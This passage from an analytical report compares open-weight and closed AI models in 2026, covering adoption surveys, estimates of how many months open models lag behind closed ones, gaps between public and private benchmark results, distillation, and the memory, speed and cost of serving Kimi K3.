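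These results can all be true because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using at least one, worldwide, May 2026 | 79% | 71% |
| Developers running at least one in production | about 40% | about 45% |
| Family uses in papers comparing several, early 2026 | 59% | about 41% |
| US companies' tokens, September 2026 | 19% | 81% |
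| US companies' spending on model use, September 2026 | 4% | 96% |

The rows describe different populations, so subtracting one from another would be a mistake. But it makes sense that the figures fall from the top of the table to the bottom, because many developers who try an open model never put it into production. Those who do may use it for a small part of the work, and each token is cheap.

Surveys that count organisations also give high figures. In McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, a 2025 survey run with the Mozilla Foundation, 63% of respondents said their organisation used an open-source AI model. *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship* (Tunguz, 2025) reports that 70% of teams building AI products used one "in some capacity". A stricter count gives a much lower number. According to Constellation Research, about one in eight of the larger business customers on Vercel's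 gateway had an open-weight model in production in June 2026.

Many more companies can try a product than depend on it, even when the supplier is closed. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey that asked companies which agent-building tools they used and which one was their main platform. OpenAI had 75 users, 52 of whom made it their main platform, while Anthropic had 45 users, 17 of whom did the same. A survey that asked only about use would have understated OpenAI's lead. The 79% figure for open models comes from a question about use.

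### What respondents don't know

Company surveys depend on respondents knowing which models their company runs. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Most of those running open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory. The survey had only 102 respondents in total, so the exact share is uncertain, but confusion on this scale could change an adoption estimate by many percentage points.

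Part of the confusion arises because companies buy finished products. Microsoft Copilot was the most widely adopted AI platform among the 3,003 US managers and executives surveyed in Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Microsoft decides which models answer a Copilot user's questions, and a manager has little reason to find out which they are. Similarly, a small firm may not know that its accounting software sends its invoices to Qwen.

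Survey questions about the future are even weaker evidence. In a Capgemini survey, 58% of the 259 executives who answered a question about their mix of models expected to use open-weight models more (EconoTimes, *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use*, 2026). *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) quotes Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, who said in August that open-weight models were among clients' top three topics of conversation, but "I don't see it at scale at this point". It also quotes a software executive who was still testing whether switching would save money. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that by late November, companies were learning to match the model to the task and were not abandoning the leading closed models.

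No survey can measure how much work each model does, because respondents don't know. An executive who says a fifth of the company's workloads run on open models may be counting projects, requests or invoices.

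## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in capability

Capability tests give some idea of how much quality a customer gives up by choosing an open-weight model, which gateway logs and surveys don't measure. Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed models. The estimates vary mostly because testers chose different questions and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

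### Turning a test score into a lag

An open-weight model's lag is usually measured as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka measured it with the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over long periods. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model scored 337 on the index. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but the lag had grown to 93 days and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

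A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a stronger open-weight model, then falls. Figures taken at release are therefore lower than averages over time. By Raschka's count, the lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. So an organisation that refuses to use Chinese models is about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far as one that accepts them.

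Closed models also improve in jumps, so the measured lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Suppose one closed model scores 320 in June and the next scores 350 in September. An open-weight model that scores 340 in November is two months behind counting from the September model, and five months behind counting from the June model. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the first choice underestimates the lag and the second overestimates it. Raschka's rule makes the first choice, so it slightly underestimates the lag. Fitting smooth trend lines to both groups avoids the problem, but can hide a real change in the trend.

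Even a perfectly measured lag does not show how far ahead the closed leader is now. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag did not measure how long open-weight models would take to reach 60, which could not be known until one did.

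### Three months, four months or seven

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on its capability index. In May 2026, it put the average since the start of 2026 at four months, or 8 points. For the second figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. Because index scores are estimates, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

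The four-month estimate relies on a generous rule. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap also suggests a lag of more than four months. Epoch found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis were more optimistic about open-weight models. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose different benchmarks for each, and timed how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which opened the reasoning era in September 2024. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues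 conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are very few points for a trend, and the halving depends on which closed model starts the third. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2, its catch-up is only about 30% faster than the second's, a much weaker trend. The method also measures the time to reach a fixed target, while closed developers keep improving their models.

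These analyses differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The average lag Epoch measured rose slightly between its two studies. yaroslavvb, who used Artificial Analysis scores, found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell as low as 2.2 months. The safest reading is that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by less than a year since 2024, usually by less than six months, and that no steady trend towards parity is visible.

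The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities (October 2026). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 in earlier internal tests. The four-month figure came from 70 narrow tests, on which GLM-5.2 performed most like a model 4.3 months older, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Developers can lengthen the cyber lag on purpose. Moonshot removed hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights,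 according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

### Public tests and private ones

Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag is the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 40%, to when an open-weight model does. Anyone can download the questions in a public test, but the owners of a private test keep the questions or the answers secret, so developers cannot practise on them.

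Artificial Analysis (2026) made a similar change to its own index in September, giving more weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming". In late October, K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Within days, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, in which private test sets or held-out answers make up 60% of the score. On this version, K3.1 Pro scored 11 points below GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model grew from 3 points to 12, although no model had changed.

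The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to known tests. They can do this without copying any answers. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build many practice environments that closely resemble a public benchmark's tasks and train the model in them. The model then improves more on the benchmark than at work in general. Epoch suspects the same and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

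But tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index also has harder tasks, which separate models that had similarly high scores on easier tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts that promise not to store anything, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The private tests also include more abstract reasoning puzzles, at which open-weight models may be worse. Still, a company's own work is like a private test in that no developer has seen it, so a buyer who has only public scores can expect the open-weight model to do somewhat worse than those scores suggest.

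### The gap at the end of 2026

Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch's capability index, five points above the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. The latest comparison on that index in Mozilla's report is from 1 September, when the best open-weight model was five points behind the closed leader.

If 169 was still the record in early November, the closed leader on 1 September scored at most 169 and the best open-weight model at most 164, assuming that Epoch did not rescale the index in between. That open-weight model is now at least 10 points behind the closed leader. For the gap to have stayed at five, K3.1 Pro would have to score 169, at least five points more than the best open-weight model scored about two months earlier. The gap in points has probably grown, but confirming this would require an Epoch score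 for K3.1 Pro.

The lag in days, meanwhile, was shorter for K3.1 Pro at release than for K3. The lag in days can shrink while the gap in points grows if closed models are improving faster, because each month of lag then equals more points. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch's index in April, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 less than seven months later, a rate of about 27 points a year and nearly double the earlier trend. At that rate, a three-month lag equals almost 7 points, up from 3.5 at the old rate.

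Open-weight models' position also depends heavily on one company, Moonshot. On 27 October, before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, the best models available to download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32 on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index. That was 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, which scored 36. Moonshot released the weights eight days later, which cut the gap with the leader by more than half.

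### Level at web design, behind in science and office work

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives results from Artificial Analysis's October tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | K3.1 Pro, 67% | below 67% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, 28% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
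| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | K3.1 Pro, 45% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert exam questions | K3.1 Pro, 37% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research on a computer | K3.1 Pro, 34% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |

K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on the test of command-line programming tasks. But on FrontierCode, which tests whether models can write code that a maintainer would merge, no open-weight model came close to the leader. FrontierCode is harder to prepare for because it is private, and it gives less credit for nearly correct work because an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero.

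In Mozilla's September comparison, Kimi K3 came first in developers' blind votes on website and interface code, leading in six of the seven categories. It scored 88.3 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, just behind OpenAI's Sol at 88.8. Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on professional office work graded by experts. Under the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Mozilla notes that vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

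The widest gap in Mozilla's comparison was in very long documents. Testers hid several facts in a text of a million tokens and asked the models to find them. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. Both models date from the first half of the year, so newer ones may do better. For a law firm that searches thousands of pages of evidence, a gap this large would rule out the open-weight model whatever its price.

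Agents also have to work through long tasks without losing track. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla calculated from METR's data that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, a lag of about 4.4 months. The task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and the longer lag that AISI found on long simulated attacks gives some reason to doubt the projection.

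In ordinary conversation, people barely notice the difference between open and closed models. The Arena website shows users two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first in the week to 22 November with 1527 points, while Kimi K3 had 1488 and K3.1 Pro 1482. A 39-point lead means users would choose Gemini over K3 about 56% of the time. Fable 5.2, the record holder on Epoch's index, scored 1503, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. These votes measure taste more than ability, but they suggest that nine months of frontier progress made little difference to the questions most people ask.

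### Does a constant lag matter less over time?

Many jobs have a fixed level of difficulty. A model that can sort invoices reliably will still be able to sort them next year, when closed models can do far harder things. If open-weight models stay six months behind while both groups improve, they will be able to do more and more existing work, and customers will have less reason to pay extra for closed models.

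Suppose the best closed model can do 60% of a fixed body of work today, and each year of progress halves the part it cannot do. Closed models can then do 80% after one year and 90% after two. Open-weight models six months behind can do 43% today, then 72% and 86%. The lag stays at six months, but the share of the work that only closed models can do falls from 17% to 8% to 4%.

Something similar seems to be happening in programming. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built annual revenue of more than $65 billion. By contrast, they think nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work. Fireworks, a hosting company that relies heavily on open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card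 matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

The weak point of the argument is the assumption that the body of work is fixed. As models improve, people also give them work they would never have given a machine before, such as running a research project for a week, and open-weight models can't do that work at first. If customers keep adding harder tasks as fast as the old ones become easy, the share of tasks that needs a closed model stays the same. The new tasks may also be worth more than the old ones.

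Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. At 98% per step, the chance is 13%. A customer who wouldn't notice the difference in a single answer could find the first agent nearly three times as useful on a long task. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true effect is smaller. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for daily work even though K3 scored higher in their tests, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around Fable.

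So far, customers' behaviour fits both arguments. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models processed a majority of tokens in August, while Anthropic kept nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers quickly move work to open-weight models that can do it, and they keep buying frontier models. For open-weight models to dominate spending as well, valuable new tasks would have to appear more slowly, or the models' lag would have to almost disappear. The second is conceivable. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. An open-weight lag of two or three months is comparable to the leads that closed developers hold over each other.

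Defenders of closed models can also argue that release dates understate their lead, because developers finish training models months before selling them. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also calculate that if Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before the company released Fable. If Anthropic had also held Fable 5.1 for 114 days, K3.1 Pro would have been about six months behind Anthropic's internal models, rather than the two months measured from public release.

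Open-weight models trail by longer when unreleased closed models are counted. This longer lag has less effect on market share, since customers cannot buy unreleased models, than on future competition, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next one. It is also the right measure for a government that wants to know how long it has between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and the day when anyone can download a model that has it.

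### How much of the catching up is distillation?

Developers who follow the frontier have some advantages over those who lead it. They know which approaches worked, and they can read published research, hire experienced people and learn directly from the leading models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. Records of long tasks are especially valuable because they show each step, such as which file the model opened, which command it ran and how it recovered from an error. Distillation gives the follower examples of good work without the expensive trial and error of discovering how to produce them.

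Distillation could explain why open-weight developers need so much less computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150. Moonshot apparently got almost the same result with about an eleventh of the computation. But better training methods and data would also reduce the computation needed, and the totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

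Other sources also give no reliable estimate of how much distillation has narrowed the gap. US security agencies have accused Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale, but the scale of the copying does not show how much it affected the finished models. Reuters reported in November that one American official called distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

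The test results hint at the limits of distillation. A model that only imitates a teacher should not normally beat it, yet K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so Moonshot must have added something of its own or combined the strengths of several teachers. Moonshot also unveiled K3.1 Pro only 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level, which left little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train on them and test the result. That may still have been possible, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. Moonshot could also have learned from older closed models.

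Closed developers can make distillation harder by blocking accounts that send huge numbers of systematic requests, showing users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, or selling their strongest models only to customers they have checked. Such measures should lengthen the lag within a few months if distillation is the main reason open-weight models keep up, but should hardly change it if distillation is a minor reason.

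If developers of closed models restricted access, trailing developers could still buy it through resellers, collect answers that users post online, or distil from the best open-weight models, whose owners cannot monitor how people use them. Strict limits would also distort measurements of the capability gap. A model available only to a few approved customers may drop out of public comparisons, and open-weight models would then appear to be catching up while they were falling further behind.

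## How much hardware an open-weight model needs

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine with enough memory for it. The best open-weight models need a server with eight of the newest data-centre chips, and the models that fit on a gaming PC are much further behind the best closed models than K3 is. A rule for memory and a rule for speed explain most of this, and also why nearly everyone who uses a large open-weight model pays a host to run it.

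### Memory for the weights

To run at a useful speed, a model has to sit in fast memory, and its weights take up

*number of parameters × bytes per parameter*.

Many developers release weights with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot designed K3 for four-bit weights, half a byte each, which reduces the estimate to 1.4 terabytes. Rounding weights to fewer bits, called quantisation, usually reduces quality somewhat. But *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) explains that K3's later training rounded the weights to four bits before each use, so the model learned to work at that precision. Running it at 8 or 16 bits would take two or four times the memory without improving its answers.

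K3 is a mixture of experts. Nearly every layer contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. K3's router picks 16 of 896, and two more experts process every token. K3 therefore uses only 104 billion parameters per token, under 4% of the total, and a conventional model of the same size would need about 27 times as much arithmetic. But the design doesn't save memory, because all 896 experts have to be ready in case the router picks them for the next token.

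The actual download is 1.56 terabytes rather than 1.4, because only the 896 experts in each layer use the four-bit format. AMD (2026), which makes accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic), added up the files and found that the four-bit experts take 1,446 gigabytes, including the scaling factors the format needs. The other 114 gigabytes are mostly parts that every token uses, which Moonshot left at 16 bits. They make up only 7% of the download but have a large effect on speed.

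### Memory for the text

A model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users. In an ordinary model, each layer stores numbers for every token so far, and later tokens can refer back to them. K3 does this in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which compresses the whole history into a store of fixed size. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on another model that uses this method, the layer looks up what the store holds under each new token's key and writes in only the difference between that and the new value, while old information gradually fades.

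AMD's figures imply that each request to K3 takes about 0.45 gigabytes of memory, however short it is, plus 14 kilobytes for every token of text. A million-token text, the longest K3 accepts, needs about 15 gigabytes. It would need about 56 gigabytes if all 93 layers stored every token. Serving a hundred people at once, each with a 100,000-token document, takes about 180 gigabytes.

### Fitting Kimi K3 into a server

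Data-centre servers usually hold eight accelerators. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 1,536, about 25 gigabytes less than K3's weights need. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out accelerators, calls planning around 1.4 terabytes the most common sizing mistake with K3. A server sized this way loads most of the weights and then runs out of memory. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so eight have 2,304, which leaves about 740 for working memory.

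However, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, says K3 "can barely fit" on such a server. One reason is that the usual way of splitting a model across chips duplicates some of it. In AMD's layout for its own 288-gigabyte chip, eight chips load 1,640 gigabytes of weights in total, because each keeps a full copy of certain parts. Each chip also keeps its own copy of the per-token record, so a million-token text takes up 15 gigabytes on every chip. Dugan estimates that a server has room for about 40 such texts, but storing eight copies of each record reduces that to about five.

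This problem is worse on older chips. Thirty-two of Nvidia's H100s have 2,560 gigabytes of memory in total, about a terabyte more than the model takes up, but Spheron calculates that duplication and other overheads leave only about 3.6 gigabytes on each 80-gigabyte chip for users' texts.

Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators joined by very fast links. That is more than the weights require, but a company with many customers also needs memory for all their texts. It can avoid storing much duplicate data by assigning different users and different experts to different accelerators. The accelerators then have to exchange a lot of data for every token, and slow links would delay them. A firm that wants K3 for its own staff can run it on eight.

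### How fast one user gets an answer

Before a model can write a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. For a single user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. The speed therefore cannot exceed

*memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*,

where bandwidth is the amount of data that the chips can read per second.

K3 uses about 137 gigabytes of weights per token. That is more than twice the roughly 58 gigabytes that the 104 billion parameters used per token would take up if all of K3's parameters had the same format. A post in the discussion forum on Moonshot AI's download page used a figure of 25 gigabytes, which is about right for the 16 chosen experts alone. AMD's list of files shows that the parts every token uses add roughly 110 gigabytes, because they have 16-bit weights.

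| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Speed limit for K3 (tokens per second) | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight B300s | 64 TB/s | about 470 | 101–113 |
| Four linked Mac Studios | 3.3 TB/s | about 24 | 14.7 |
| Used two-processor server with ordinary memory | 0.32 TB/s | about 2.3 | none (proposal only) |

The Mac result comes from MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents. It supports the larger figure. The machines reached about 60% of the limit in the table, whereas a limit based on 58 gigabytes would have been 57 tokens per second.

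The B300 server reached less than a quarter of its limit in three separate tests. Duplication explains part of the shortfall. In AMD's layout, each chip reads about 27 gigabytes per token, rather than the 17 it would read if the 137 gigabytes were split evenly, which lowers the limit to roughly 290 tokens per second. The chips must also exchange results in every layer, and starting thousands of tiny calculations takes time. The shortfall is larger for the cluster of 32 H100s. It has at least as much total bandwidth as the B300 server, but Spheron cites a measured speed of 5.8 tokens per second. The H100s sit in four separate servers and have to convert the four-bit weights to 16 bits before using them.

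Ordinary memory works, but slowly. The forum post proposed a used server with 1.5 terabytes of it and predicted 3 to 6 tokens per second, with two old graphics cards handling the parts of the model that every token uses. The cards have 64 gigabytes between them, too little to hold those parts at 16 bits, and the poster had not yet built the machine. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* reports that another user built a similar machine, with 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory and two gaming cards, and ran K3 on it after shrinking the model to about two bits per parameter.

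Four tokens per second is close to reading speed, but K3 reasons at length before it answers. If it reasons for 5,000 tokens, the user waits about 20 minutes for the answer to begin. K3 also takes time to read its input. The home machine read 50 to 70 tokens per second and the Macs read 238, so the Macs would need about seven minutes to read 100,000 tokens of code. An agent may do that many times in one job. In MindStudio's test, the Macs took hours to build an app.

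Speculative decoding gets around the speed rule by having a small model guess the next several tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so a single reading of the weights can yield several tokens. vLLM's developers used this method to raise K3's speed for one user from 111 to 331 tokens per second on eight chips. LMSYS (2026), which develops a rival program, reported 423. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. In vLLM's tests, K3 produced about 4.7 tokens per pass on code and similar work but only 2.6 on creative writing.

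### Why shared servers are so much cheaper

A server can read a parameter once and apply it to several users' tokens at the same time, so hosts process many requests together, which is called batching. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia's hardware, measured the effect of batching for K3 on a single B300 server, without speculative decoding.

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
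|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 4 | 73 | 293 |
| 16 | 44 | 703 |
| 32 | 35 | 1,126 |
| 64 | 27.5 | 1,759 |

With 64 users, the server produced 17 times as many tokens per hour on the same hardware, and each user still received them faster than most people read. The requests and answers were only 128 tokens long, so a server handling long documents would do worse.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from small batches than conventional models do, because different users' tokens need different experts. If the router chose experts at random, a batch of 64 tokens would need about 68% of the experts in each layer. The server would then read about 1,100 gigabytes per batch, or 17 gigabytes per token instead of 137, an eightfold saving. Openzeka measured a larger saving, probably because users also share the time that the chips spend exchanging data. With a thousand users, the server would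 read practically all of the weights at each step, but only 1.6 gigabytes per token. Extra users then add almost no reading, and the limit becomes the chips' arithmetic capacity or the memory for users' texts. Larger clusters have more of both, which is another reason for Moonshot's advice about 64 accelerators.

CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran DeepSeek-R1 on a cluster of that size, with 68 linked Nvidia chips, and served 16,384 requests at once. Each request received about 27 tokens per second, the same as each of Openzeka's 64 users. Each chip produced about 6,500 tokens per second, 30 times as many as in Openzeka's test. R1 is a smaller model, with about a third of K3's active parameters, so batch size explains only part of the difference.

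Hosts have to trade speed for each user against total output. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, a chip that gives each user 50 tokens per second processes 6,083 tokens per second in total. At 150 per user, the total falls to 2,075. (These totals include input tokens, so they look much higher than Openzeka's.) Speculative decoding doesn't remove this trade-off. In Openzeka's test, it nearly doubled the speed for a single user but made no difference with 16 users. With 64, when the server had little spare capacity for checking guesses that turned out wrong, it cut the output by more than half.

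A private server with only one user would be idle most of the time. Dugan estimates that a heavy user consumes 50 million tokens a month. Openzeka's server could generate about 4.6 billion in that time, so one heavy user would need about 1% of its capacity. Dugan calculates that this user would pay about 40 times as much for rented accelerators as for a hosted service.

Batching helps closed models just as much, since their owners run large clusters too. It also favours popular models, because a host can only batch requests for the same model. A hundred open-weight models with a few users each therefore cost far more per token than one model with all of those users. Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate their customers on a handful of models, while open-weight hosts often split the demand for a single model. Seven providers were selling K3 soon after its release, which left each with smaller batches.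 The most efficient arrangement for open weights may therefore be a few large hosts running a few models, which would look much like the closed market to customers.

### From one server to a phone

K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, is the same size as K3, and Spheron ran it on one B300 server, where it wrote 2,073 tokens per second for 64 requests. One new server is therefore enough for a model that came close to the best closed model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) put it three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index when Moonshot launched it on 23 October. The gap was 12 points on the harder version that replaced that index days later. According to Mozilla's September report, using only one server means giving up ten index points. K3 was three points behind the closed leader on the same index at that time, so Mozilla probably had smaller or older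 servers in mind.

Organisations with older servers have to use the previous generation of models. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, puts the memory needed for Kimi K2.6 in four-bit form at about 640 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, so K2.6 fits easily. In the tests by Cloutier and colleagues, K2.6 outperformed Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. The owner of such a server can therefore run a model comparable to the best closed models of about a year ago.

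At this level, anyone who can rent a server and follow instructions can run the model, including a small company, a university group or a determined individual. Spheron's guide allows 50 minutes to get K3 running on rented H100s, most of it for the download. Fine-tuning all of K3's weights is harder. Dugan notes that it requires more than four bits per parameter, and at 16 bits the weights alone would fill three B300 servers. Methods that leave the original weights fixed and train a small add-on need much less hardware.

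Workstations can run very large models, but slowly. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes four linked desktop PCs running Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch's capability index. That is close to the score of GPT-5, the leading closed model in August 2025, and 26 points below the current record. For K3, a commenter on Moonshot AI's download page recommended linking 16 DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, for a little over $100,000. The commenter had not tried this setup, and also said that the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio was no longer on sale.

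A smaller model may be a better choice for one machine. Another user on Moonshot's forum ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on a used two-processor server and got about 15 tokens per second without a graphics card, or 30 with two old gaming cards. The updated V4.1 Flash was the best open-weight model on FrontierCode in October, though it was well behind the leading closed model. If it is the same size as V4 Flash, it should run at a similar speed on that server. But the user had shrunk the model to two bits per parameter, and V4.1 Flash shrunk that much would probably perform worse than the version tested on FrontierCode. In practice, the people who can run models at this tier are hobbyists and small firms with several thousand dollars, technical skill and a good reason to keep their data on their own machines.

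A single consumer graphics card is the first tier that millions of people already own. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 26 billion parameters and uses 4 billion of them per token. By the memory rule, its four-bit weights take 13 gigabytes. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out accelerators, puts the real figure at about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a 16-gigabyte card. It reports a speed of 85 tokens per second on consumer hardware, nearly as fast as K3 on a B300 server, because the card reads so few weights for each token.

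The loss in capability is much larger for users limited to one GPU. Mozilla found that they lost 23 index points in September. A single GPU can be a data-centre chip with several times the memory of a gaming card, so most PC owners may lose even more.

Epoch AI's finding that consumer cards catch up with the frontier within a year dates from August 2025, and its list of research on open-weight models had no newer version of that result in late November 2026. Mozilla's figure of 23 points below the leader allows a rough check. Fable 5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index in June, so if the leader was still at about that level in September, the best one-GPU model was at about 37. GPT-5.4 had already scored 51 in March. If the scores are comparable, the one-GPU model was more than six months behind, which is compatible with Epoch's finding but doesn't confirm it. Even if the lag is still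 a year, the capability gap is larger than before, because closed models have recently improved about twice as fast.

Phones have less memory than a gaming PC, and the operating system and other apps use some of it. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes in four-bit form, so it fits comfortably. Models of this size can handle narrow tasks, like the cassava diagnosis that Krikorian described.

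Much larger models can also run on a phone if the software keeps most experts in storage and loads only those needed for the next token. Willison (2026) mentions a developer who ran a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen on an iPhone this way at 0.6 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer would take more than eight minutes. It is this slow because storage is much slower than memory. If a laptop's drive reads 7 gigabytes per second, fetching the 26 gigabytes of experts that K3 needs for one token takes almost four seconds, and a 1,000-token answer takes about an hour. Almost anyone with a recent phone can run an open-weight model, but the models that run at a usable speed don't compete with Claude or GPT.

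## What buying, renting and paying per token cost

During 2026, the machines that run AI models became more expensive to buy and rent, while the price hosts charge per token fell. Both changes discourage self-hosting. At late-November prices, a company that rents a server for Kimi K3 and uses it for short questions must keep about three quarters of the server's capacity busy, day and night, to match what hosts charge. A small model on a home computer costs more per token than hosts charge, even if the computer runs constantly.

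### Memory, desktops and servers

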